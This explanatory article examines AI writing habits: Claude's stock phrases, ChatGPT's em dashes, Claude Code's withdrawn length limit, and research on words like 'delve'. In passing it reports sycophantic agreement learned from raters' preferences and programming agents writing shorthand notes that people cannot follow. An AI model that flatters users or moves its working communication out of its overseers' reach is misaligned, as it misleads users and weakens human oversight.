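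None of these statements includes a count of stock phrases. Clearer writing might contain fewer of them, or it might just be better organised, with as many as before. Anthropic also says Sonnet 5.5 typically needs far fewer tokens than its predecessor for the same work. If some of that saving comes from shorter replies, users will see a stock phrase less often even if its rate per 10,000 words stays the same.

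Anthropic's safety tests don't fill the gap, because a model can do well on them and still overuse a word like "load-bearing". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The improvements it lists from Anthropic's safety work concern conduct, such as taking fewer actions that are hard to reverse.

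Jadhav's history ends on 3 November, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Nobody has published a count of that model's stock phrases to compare with the one for Opus 4.7. A count would need to look for new phrases as well as old ones, since a search for "load-bearing" would have found almost nothing in Opus 4.6 while users were complaining about "genuinely".

### Why one phrase follows another

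Jadhav describes a cycle of about three months. Users notice a phrase and report it, someone starts tracking it, and the next model no longer uses it. By then, there is another phrase to complain about.

But older habits can persist while a newer one gets most of the attention. "Load-bearing" survived at least two releases after Opus 4.7, and joladev was still complaining about "honest takes" three months after Anthropic removed the ban on "honestly".

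Shifting attention may also explain part of the succession. Users tend to complain about whatever irritates them most, so when a developer removes the worst habit, they start complaining about the next worst, even if it is no more common than before. But if the user's count is roughly right, this can't explain "load-bearing", which was rare in Opus 4.6 and common in Opus 4.7.

Each round of training more likely introduced its own habits than replaced "genuinely" with "load-bearing". Blocking a word in software can promote a near-synonym, because the model's probabilities for the remaining words go up in proportion. Suppose that at some point in a sentence a model would choose "genuinely" 40% of the time, "truly" 30% and other words 30%. With "genuinely" blocked, "truly" rises to 50%. Training against a word may have a similar effect. But "load-bearing" would rarely fit where "genuinely" had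 been, because the phrases had different uses. Claude used "You're absolutely right!" to agree, "genuinely" to sound sincere and "load-bearing" to mark importance.

### The constitution hypothesis

The most specific theory about "genuinely" concerns Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training that describes how Claude should behave and why. The version published in January 2026 has roughly 30,000 words and contains "genuine" or "genuinely" 46 times, or about 15 times per 10,000 words. That is slightly higher than the rate of "load-bearing" that the user counted in Opus 4.7.

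The constitution could affect Claude's vocabulary through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person scores the answers, in this case by how well they follow the constitution. If that model also gave slightly higher scores to answers that sound like the constitution, training would make "genuinely" more common. Claude could also pick up the wording more directly if Anthropic trains it to imitate examples based on the document.

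Users reported the habit in Sonnet 4.5, which came out about four months before Anthropic published the constitution. This is an objection to the idea that the constitution caused the habit, but Anthropic was using versions of the document before publishing it. In November 2025 a user got Opus 4.5 to reproduce a shorter version, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that it was real. Whether the objection holds depends on whether Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier draft and how often that draft used "genuinely", neither of which is public.

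The habit could also have shaped the constitution. If Anthropic's staff used a Claude model to help write the document, the model may have added a word it already overused. The 46 uses would then be a result of the habit, and something else would have to explain how it began. The document could still have made the habit worse in the next model, creating a loop like the one OpenAI described for goblins, with the constitution in place of reused answers.

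Another difficulty is that OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra also lists "genuinely", although OpenAI does not, as far as anyone knows, train its models on Anthropic's constitution. So a model can evidently overuse the word for other reasons. The constitution might still explain why Claude used it more than other models did, if it did, but nobody has published the comparison.

One user asked Claude Code whether any wording in the constitution might produce odd habits. Its reply of about 1,000 words used "genuine" ten times, and when the user asked for specific words, it named "genuinely" first. This is weak evidence, because Claude has no record of which rewards changed its weights, and discussing a document full of "genuinely" makes the word more likely anyway. Anthropic could test the theory by training two copies of one model, one with the published constitution and the other with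 a version that omits those 46 words. If both copies used "genuinely" equally often in ordinary conversations, the document's wording would not be the cause.

### Raters, agents and watermarks

Another theory is that the people or models that judge answers during training rate the style highly. There is good evidence for this with "You're absolutely right!". According to Jadhav, Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched their own view, and that training on such preferences teaches a model to agree with users.

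This could also explain the later phrases, though many users doubt it because hardly anyone seems to like them. A rater who sees "load-bearing" once, in one of two answers, may find it precise and vivid, while a programmer who has already seen it five times that day is annoyed by the sixth. Because the rater scores each answer separately, no score reflects how tiresome the phrase becomes across hundreds of answers. The judge may also be another model, which doesn't become annoyed by repetition.

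A researcher could run the same kind of word-swap test here as for the goblin reward, by replacing "important" with "load-bearing" in ordinary paragraphs and having judges score both versions. If the "load-bearing" versions scored higher, this would show that judges could have rewarded the word, but not that Anthropic's judges did.

A third proposal concerns programming agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent often writes notes that only another model will read. It may divide a task among several copies of itself, then condense their summaries into a message for the user. If training rewards only the finished program, it would not penalize private shorthand that another model can follow but a person can't, and the final message might refer to things the user never saw. Some users say that a new Claude session can easily follow notes that they can't understand themselves.

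This theory explains the compressed sentences that Deng describes better than it explains the individual phrases. "Genuinely" and "You're absolutely right!" add length but no information, so a pressure to be brief should have removed them. "Load-bearing" is longer than "key", and when Claude applies it to everything, it is as uninformative to another model as it is to a person. The theory would be stronger if someone had shown that agents finish more tasks with notes in Claudish than in plain English.

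Some users have blamed watermarking, which makes AI text detectable by slightly shifting a model's word choices. The timing rules this out for most of the quirk's history. Complaints about "load-bearing" were already four months old in late August 2026, when John Gruber (2026) wrote that Anthropic had said Claude was going to start using watermarking.

The remaining theories may each explain a different habit. Raters' preferences might explain the stock phrases of agreement, the constitution might explain "genuinely", and communication between agents might explain the dense technical style. Anthropic could test these theories with the kind of reward audit that OpenAI ran for goblins.

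### Claude's phrases in public code

Programmers publish text that Claude writes for them, so outsiders can study Claude's style without access to private conversations. Much of this text is on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer proposes a change to a project there by opening a pull request, which has a title and a description of the change. AI agents now write many pull requests.

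Louis Abraham has analysed the descriptions of more than 460,000 pull requests, using software that groups them by the words they contain, without a list of words to look for. The version of the project that Gruber quoted in August 2026 sorted every description into one of eight groups. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber presents this as evidence of how repetitive Claude is.

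Abraham is more cautious and says the project does not track Claude's habits, because that would require knowing which descriptions Claude wrote. It shows only that a certain vocabulary has spread. Abraham also tried adding model release dates to the analysis but did not find the result compelling.

The growth of this group could have more than one cause. Let $a$ be the share of descriptions that Claude wrote, $c$ the share of Claude's descriptions that fall into the group, and $h$ the share of all other descriptions that do. The group's overall share is then

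$$s = a\,c + (1-a)\,h$$

Suppose Claude's style never changed, with 90% of its descriptions always in the group, and nobody else wrote this way. If Claude's share of all descriptions rose from 1.1% to 50%, the group would grow from 1% to 45%, matching the reported rise. The same growth could also come from a change in Claude's style, from other models with similar habits, or from people who have started to write like Claude, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

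For example, in *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, Wayne (2026) counted more than 17,000 public pull requests with "spine" in the title in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025. The total number of pull requests grew only about 1.5-fold, so the share with "spine" in the title grew about 13-fold, to roughly one in 6,500.

Wayne then tried to find out which model was responsible. The monthly count grew by about half each month from January to April, then doubled in May and again in June. Opus 4.8 came out too late in May to explain that month's rise. GPT-5.5 came out in April and might have contributed, but the count had already been growing for months. Steady growth like this would be expected if more programmers were using models that already had the habit. A new model with a new habit would more likely cause a jump around its release.

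People are also picking up the words. Deng admits to calling things "gated" or "byte-identical" after long hours with programming agents. Others rewrite their own sentences so nobody will think Claude wrote them. Both habits blur the difference between human and machine writing that such studies rely on.

Researchers could compare the wording of pull requests with and without the "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line, which marks some of the code changes Claude helped make, month by month. But many users turn the line off, so the pull requests without it would still contain plenty of Claude's writing. Users who leave it on may also be less likely to edit Claude's text, so the pull requests with it would probably make Claude's habits look stronger than they are across all its published work.

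Public text can also end up in training data. OpenAI suspected that goblins spread when it reused its own models' answers, which it could search and filter. Text on GitHub is available to every developer, mostly without a label showing who or what wrote it. Suppose people use "load-bearing" once per 100,000 words and Claude writes a tenth of a collection (both figures are invented). If Claude uses the term 12 times per 10,000 words, the rate counted for Opus 4.7, it will appear about 13 times as often in the collection as in human writing. A model that simply imitated the collection would use the term about 1.3 times per 10,000 words, roughly a ninth of Claude's rate.

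A model trained on a mix of human and AI text therefore picks up a weaker form of the habit, but it still starts well above the human rate, and its own reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit again. Models from other companies may pick it up in the same way. As with goblins, a word filter would also delete legitimate uses, such as writing about actual load-bearing walls.

The mixture would also make Claude's overuse look smaller than it is if a researcher compared Claude with pull requests from 2026, because some of that text would be Claude's own. Older text avoids this problem, but it is an imperfect baseline because programmers' vocabulary also changes for other reasons.

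### Replacing the words on screen

Some users gave up on changing what Claude writes and altered the displayed text instead. On 14 July 2026 joladev published, partly as a joke, a short script for Claude Code that does this. It uses a hook, a point at which Claude Code runs a program supplied by the user. Just before Claude Code displays text, the script replaces any of four phrases it finds there. "Load-bearing" becomes "cooked", "seam" becomes "whatchamacallit", "honest take" becomes "spicy doodad", and "you're absolutely right" becomes "I'm a complete clown". Users can choose more sensible replacements.

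The script is purely an output-level control. Unlike a system prompt instruction, which influences Claude's word choice, it acts after Claude has chosen the words, so it works whether or not the model follows instructions. It changes only the text on the user's screen, not the model's weights. If Claude writes "load-bearing" in a file or a pull request description, the term stays there, and a user who later searches the file for the replacement shown on screen won't find it.

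Even on the screen, the script matches words without regard to their meaning, so advice about renovating a house could mention a "cooked wall" instead of a load-bearing one. The script also matches only exact words. It changes "seam" but not "seams", so the "load-bearing seams" that joladev complains about would appear as "cooked seams". If Claude Code passes on the text in pieces, a phrase split between two of them will also stay unchanged.

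Deng built a more ambitious tool that translates Claudish into plainer English. It runs a small neural network on the user's own computer, and the demonstration includes a dictionary of common expressions. A translator can rewrite a whole compressed sentence, where replacing one word would not help much. But if it mistranslates the sentence, it could give the user a clear explanation of something Claude did not write, which is a more serious error than joladev's script is likely to make, since at worst that would probably insert a silly word.

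## Instructing a model to stop: ChatGPT's em dashes and Claude Code's length limit

ChatGPT's best-known habit was its frequent use of the em dash (—), the long dash that sets off an aside or a break in thought. Many readers took it as a sign that a machine had written the text. People who used ChatGPT for letters or essays therefore wanted to get rid of it, and the obvious way was to tell the model to stop.

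Telling ChatGPT to stop using em dashes often failed. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that large numbers of dashes came back two drafts after each reminder. Another had tried standing instructions and a customised version of the chatbot, and said the dashes returned within a minute. A third posted ChatGPT's apology for the habit, which contained two em dashes.

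One user in the thread did report success with a prompt that told the chatbot to play a meticulous student who would fail for using a single em dash. The chatbot wrote two essays without any, whereas two essays written without the prompt had contained five and eight. But the user had also switched to another version of the chatbot, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference.

ChatGPT users can save custom instructions, which the model reads in every conversation. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had become better at following custom instructions that forbade em dashes, writing that it "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI also confirmed the change on Threads. Perez (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s fixed ChatGPT’s em dash problem*, wrote that ChatGPT would drop the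 dashes "if you tell it to", so users who had not written such an instruction still got the default style.

OpenAI intended ChatGPT to use more em dashes, but not as many as it did. Chambers, in *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, quotes Altman as saying that the company added em dashes because many users liked them, and that there were now too many.

### Where the dashes came from

Altman's remark doesn't explain why other companies' models have the habit. One theory was that it came from the people who rate answers during training, some of whom live in African countries and might favour the punctuation of their own English. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke checked this against a collection of Nigerian English and found about 0.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, roughly a tenth of the usual estimate for English. Raters who preferred their own style would therefore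 have made the dash rarer.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that the em dash habit comes from markdown, the symbols programmers use to mark headings, lists and bold text. Training data contains a lot of markdown, in which dashes often separate parts of a document. When a prompt asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation.

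Freeburg's test gives this theory little support. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or about 0.5 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in the eight published essays Freeburg used for comparison. The finished version produced none. Chambers also found no em dashes in any of eight Llama models, so later training can evidently remove em dashes as well as add them. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain a high rate as the influence of markdown amplified by later training, and a low rate as that influence suppressed by later training.

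### What a ban achieved in 2026

Freeburg also measured how well banning em dashes works. In February and March 2026, four models wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under three sets of instructions. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instructions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
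| No markdown and no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

With GPT-4.1, the explicit ban removed two-thirds of the em dashes but left nearly four per essay, slightly more than the human essays averaged. If those dashes were spread randomly across the essays, about 98% of essays would contain at least one, so a user would see the ban fail almost every time. In essays of about 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used even more dashes, and the ban left 6.97 per 1,000 words.

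The two newer models followed the instruction in every essay. This result fits Altman's announcement but doesn't test it directly, because Freeburg used the developer interface, without ChatGPT's custom instructions. Ten essays per model are also too few to rule out an occasional dash.

### Why a prompt doesn't enforce a rule

A ban in a prompt only changes how likely the software is to pick each token. No part of this process checks the result against the ban, so if the em dash still has some probability, the software will sometimes pick it.

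Small probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer has $n$ places where a dash could go and the model uses one at each place with probability $q$, independently of the others. The share of answers with at least one dash is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

As an invented example, if an answer has 40 places where a dash could go and the model uses one at each place 5% of the time, 87% of answers contain a dash. If an instruction cuts that rate tenfold, to 0.5%, the average number of dashes per answer falls from two to 0.2, but 18% of answers still contain at least one. Over a conversation of ten answers, the chance of at least one dash is again 87%. For only 1% of answers to contain a dash, the instruction would have to cut the rate at each place about 200-fold.

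In practice the places aren't independent, because the model reads its own earlier text. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes puts spaces around its em dashes and sometimes doesn't, but keeps to one style within an answer. If the dashes themselves cluster in the same way, fewer answers will contain one than the formula predicts, but those answers will contain more of them. This may also help explain why the dashes returned after a few drafts, since earlier drafts usually stay in the conversation and their dashes give the model a pattern to continue.

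### How well models obey negative instructions

Whether a model follows an instruction to stop also depends on how strong the original tendency is. Rana (*Semantic Gravity Wells*, 2026) tested this with 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability $P_0$ that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, would give that word, then had the model answer each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use it.

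When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of answers, and when it was 0.8 or more, in 44%. Rana summarised the trend with a fitted curve:

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The curve gives about 6% for $P_0=0.1$ and 39% for $P_0=0.9$. It describes the average well but not individual prompts, which varied widely at every level of $P_0$.

A popular explanation for such failures is that naming a word, even to ban it, makes the model more likely to use it. Rana found that the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed, but also in 13% of those where it succeeded. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough. In the remaining failures, it changed the probability little.

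When the model chose its answer, it usually gave more weight to the banned word in the instruction than to "Do not", whether or not it obeyed. This happened in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so the earlier clue that seemed to support the elephant theory was misleading.

Rana suggests that a ban might work better if it doesn't name the banned word, but did not test this. In one encouraging result from Freeburg, the instruction to avoid markdown cut Opus 4.6's em dash rate by 98% without mentioning em dashes. The same instruction cut GPT-4.1's rate by only 29%, so the wording probably matters less than the model.

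One-word answers are also an unusual test, because the ban rules out the only natural reply, whereas a writer can nearly always replace an em dash with a comma or a full stop. The game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones, falls between these cases. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play it with 194 Italian cards. Without being told which words were forbidden, the models produced valid descriptions for only about a quarter to a third of the cards.

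Once the prompt listed the forbidden words, Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them on 72.2% when it answered immediately and 97.4% when it could reason first. Reasoning lets a model plan around the forbidden words before answering. The errors that remained with reasoning were all words related to a forbidden word, which the prompt had also ruled out, rather than the forbidden word itself. The descriptions were at most 30 words long, so the same models would have more opportunities to break the rules in a longer text.

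### Blocking tokens

Developers who need more certainty can change the probabilities directly. Before the software turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, it can add a fixed number, or bias, to the score of any token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, the probability becomes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With all biases at zero, this is the ordinary softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. A bias of −2.3 on one token cuts its odds tenfold. Where the token had a 5% chance, it now has about 0.5%, but where it had a 90% chance, it still has 47%. A mild penalty therefore fails where the tendency is strongest, much as the written bans did in Rana's experiment.

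OpenAI lets developers set a bias between −100 and 100 for each token on some of its models. The software uses the bias to change the token's score after the model has computed it, so the model doesn't have to follow an instruction. A bias of −100 lowers the token's odds by a factor of about $10^{43}$, so the software will practically never draw it. In OpenAI's example, a model completing a sentence about what you need to make soup may write "saucepan" once "pot" is blocked.

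But the bias applies to tokens, and one word can correspond to several tokens. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, was an early user of the method and let players ban words. Some players wanted to ban "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character died. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* explains that the vocabulary contained three versions of the word as single tokens, depending on the capital letter and the space before it. A fourth version, in lower case with no space, consisted of several tokens, so the model could still write it when the other three were blocked.

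To stop one OpenAI model from using em dashes, sam-paech's script *squash the em-dash* blocks 54 tokens. Some of these tokens join the dash to a word, as in "—and" or "—which", and others join it to a quotation mark or a line break. A developer has to compile a new list for any model that divides text into tokens differently. The script deliberately allows the ordinary hyphen, so the model can still put a hyphen between spaces where the dash would have gone.

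Blocking only the em dash would still let a model use the slightly shorter en dash (–) in its place. In Chambers's test, Claude Opus 4.1 used no em dashes but five en dashes. The script therefore blocks en dashes too, but writers need them for ranges such as "1914–1918". A model with these biases also couldn't quote a poem with its original dashes, because the bias is the same wherever the token appears.

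Trying to block every variant of a word can block many unrelated words too. Candussio and colleagues also tested a version of Taboo in which the software blocked any token that began like a forbidden word or formed the beginning of one. One card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria", roughly "what a misery". Because the phrase contains "per" (for) and "la" (the), the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the start of *larghezza* (width), compared with an average of 469 per card.

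This crude method raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5%, and the descriptions were still usable. Human players guessed the right word from 38% of the descriptions written while words were blocked, compared with 23% of those written when a prompt told the model to avoid the words. The 38% also includes descriptions from a more selective method that, like the Antislop software, steps in only after a whole word has appeared. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the block made the models paraphrase more precisely, while the written ban made them vague. But when gpt-oss-20b couldn't reason first, it often wrote the word it was supposed to describe, which hadn't been blocked.

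### What replaced the dash

By autumn 2026, some new models hardly used em dashes even when nobody told them to stop. The marketing agency Graphite had models write articles on nearly 10,000 topics that human writers had also covered, using a fixed prompt that didn't mention em dashes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both used em dashes far less than the human writers did.

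Arena, which compares chatbots' answers, found a similar fall in conversation. *AI写作特征减少* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives 15.2 dashes per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.8 for Opus 5.5. The Opus 5 figure is five times Graphite's for the same model. The two may count dashes differently, but the kind of text probably matters too. Graphite's report, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), found that Opus 5 used em dashes in articles about as often as people do, so a model can overuse the dash in chat while its articles look normal.

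Arena's other figures suggest that Opus 5.5 often ends a sentence where Opus 5 would have continued after a dash. The average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03, which means about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words, while dashes and semicolons together fell by about 19 per 1,000 words. Semicolons alone fell from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words, so they didn't replace the dashes. Averages alone can't prove that new sentences did.

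Other habits grew at the same time. Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while Opus 5 had used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Graphite counted 2,548 expressions that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's em dash rate was 88% below the human rate, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" 12 times as often as people did. When thousands of expressions are compared, some will become more common in any new version, so the decline of the em dash didn't necessarily cause these phrases to grow.

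Using fewer em dashes also didn't make every model sound more natural. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), reported a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which models answered 900 questions without a system prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply, while the newer Fable 5.2 averaged about one per 20 replies. Yet in comparisons of which model sounded more natural, Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of only 25%. Its replies were also 43% shorter and less informative, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the dash itself, but it does show that counting one well-known habit is a poor way to measure how natural a model sounds.

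Neither Graphite nor Arena can tell how Anthropic reduced the em dashes in Fable 5.2, and according to 爱范儿, Anthropic has not said which part of training did it. Druck told Franzen that developers probably have tests for specific well-known habits and try to remove them. Pew Research Center found that em dashes on web pages rose from 5.79 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 11.19 in January 2026, so developers who train on recent pages may have to remove the habit again.

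### Claude Code's length limit

It was unclear whether ChatGPT would follow instructions to avoid em dashes. Claude Code apparently did follow its length limit, and that caused the trouble.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a lot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this as a quirk that makes the model smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce it through training, product design and the system prompt. The company added a line to the prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file. The line also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

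Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and saw no decline in its evaluations. It released the line on 16 April 2026 with Opus 4.7. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line. It withdrew the line on 20 April. The company doesn't name the evaluation or say whether the 3% is a relative fall or a difference in percentage points.

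Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit caused the loss either. One plausible reason is that the text a model has already written affects what it does next. Claude can reason before it answers, but if it also works out part of a plan in the text between tool calls, the 25-word limit cuts that part short. This would fit Anthropic's view that the extra words help with hard problems. A ban on em dashes is less risky in this way, because a comma can usually replace the dash without losing content.

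Anthropic's employees had worked with similar limits before the release. On 31 March the company accidentally published Claude Code's source code, which it blamed on human error in packaging (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). An analysis of the code, *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), found the limits of 25 and 100 words in the prompt for employees. The prompt for outside users contained only the instruction to "be extra concise".

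The employees' version differed in other ways that may have hidden the length limit's harm. It included an instruction to run tests before reporting that a task was complete, and for larger changes it started a second agent to try to break the first one's work. These checks, which outside users didn't have, could have caught mistakes that the limit caused. Anthropic hasn't said that this happened, but it does say that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

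The limit may also have reduced output very little. Medina's *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* puts the reduction in output tokens in the internal version at about 1.2%. That figure predates Opus 4.7, a wordier model whose output the limit might have reduced more.

### Finding the harmful line

Anthropic identified the line through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. Let $L$ be the full set of lines in the prompt and $S(L)$ the model's score on an evaluation with that prompt. The effect of removing line $i$ is

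$$\Delta_i=S(L\setminus\{i\})-S(L)$$

where $L\setminus\{i\}$ is the prompt without line $i$. Suppose, with invented scores, that Claude solves 70% of the tasks with the full prompt. If it solves 73% without the length limit and about 70% without any other single line, the limit is the likely cause.

A real loss of three percentage points is easy to miss in a test of 500 tasks. At a success rate of about 70%, chance alone gives the difference between two independent runs a standard error of 2.9 points. With 5,000 tasks the standard error is 0.9 points, and the same loss would be clear. Running both prompts on the same tasks also helps, because some tasks are hard with either prompt. The choice of tasks matters as much as their number, since a limit on text between tool calls will do little harm in tasks that need only one or two steps.

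Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of lines that act together. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies. A prompt of 100 lines has 4,950 pairs, too many to test routinely. To find out whether the length limit was harmful by itself, Anthropic could compare four prompts: one with only the limit, one with only the other recent changes, one with both and one with neither.

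InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the length limit was withdrawn, and who wrote a script to counteract them and other guidance. The user complained about the words "short and concise", which weren't part of the withdrawn line, so older, overlapping requests for brevity, like the one in the leaked code, may have stayed in place. InfoQ takes the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems at once, so its success can't show that the length limit was to blame.

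Anthropic couldn't have identified the line from users' complaints either. The complaints began in early March, weeks before the line was released, and two other changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users in the same period. One was the bug that kept clearing Claude's old reasoning. The other, made on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

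Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model, unlike the length limit, which also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will try it for longer and release it gradually. More employees will also use exactly the same version as the public.

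These measures should catch a similar loss earlier if at least one of the evaluations is sensitive to it. They are less helpful to people outside the company. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and wanted it at least to tell users about such changes. Anthropic said it would explain its product decisions in more depth on a new social media account, but did not promise to announce every prompt change.

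## "Delve" and "not X but Y": experiments on causes and remedies

Anthropic could test Claude Code's prompt one line at a time because it controls the prompt. Outside researchers have no access to the training of commercial models, so they have studied verbal habits through published text, experiments with paid participants, and open models that they can retrain. Much of this work concerns single words such as "delve" and the sentence pattern "not X but Y".

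### Excess words in scientific abstracts

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* summarises a study by Kobak and colleagues, who measured the change in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and about 40% in some groups of papers.

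An estimate of this kind needs no knowledge of who wrote which abstract. Let $q$ be the share of abstracts that would contain a certain word if earlier trends had continued, and $p$ the share that actually contain it. If language models caused the whole excess, the share $a$ of abstracts that they processed must satisfy

$$a \ge p-q$$

Suppose that, based on earlier years, we expect 1% of abstracts to contain a word, but 6% do. Models then processed at least 5% of the abstracts, and probably more, because they don't use the word every time. The expected share, $q$, may be wrong because a new disease or research method can also make words surge, so style words are safer evidence than words tied to a topic.

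Writers also react to such lists. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Geng and Trotta, which found that some words linked to ChatGPT had become less common again while others kept rising.

### Where the words come from

Excess vocabulary shows that a habit has reached published text, but not how the model acquired it. In their first paper on "delve", Juzek and Ward of Florida State University looked for the cause. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis*, they found no evidence that the models' architecture, the raw training text or the decoding algorithm (the rule for picking each token) was responsible. Their results were consistent with human feedback playing a role, but didn't establish that it did.

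Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then tested the effect of human feedback more directly. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and cut each in half. They had two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves. One was the base version, and the other was the finished "Instruct" version, which had also been trained on preference data. Each version produced over two million words.

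The Instruct version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base version. For "nuanced", the figures were 51.4 and 0.6, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is unreliable, because 0.6 per million corresponds to only one or two uses in the whole base sample. The method also picked out "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version wrote about it. Still, of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also significantly more common in its text than in the real, human-written second halves.

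Training after pretraining also changes style more broadly. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their finished versions continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the finished models'. Machines wrote both sets, so machine authorship alone can't explain the difference.

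Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference data, because the finished models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward thought fine-tuning was an unlikely cause because nobody had shown that it led to overused words. Later evidence weakens that argument. Parikh found that "serendipity" entered one OLMo model during fine-tuning, and Hamilton and Mimno traced another habit to particular documents. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) report in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that one open model's fondness for stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias came from 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

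### Do people prefer the overused words?

In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward tested whether human judges favour these words. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve", because readers might recognise those as signs of AI. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up how strongly the Instruct version favoured its words, then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts on the same topic and kept 30 pairs, matched for length.

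Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers who often rate answers for AI companies. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

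Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their figures make it less certain. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gave an estimate of 0.524 and a z value of 33.2. That z value tests the estimate against zero, but no preference would be 0.5. The two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

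The pairs also differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully control, such as sentence structure. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out the way "delve" does, but they noticed this only after seeing the data.

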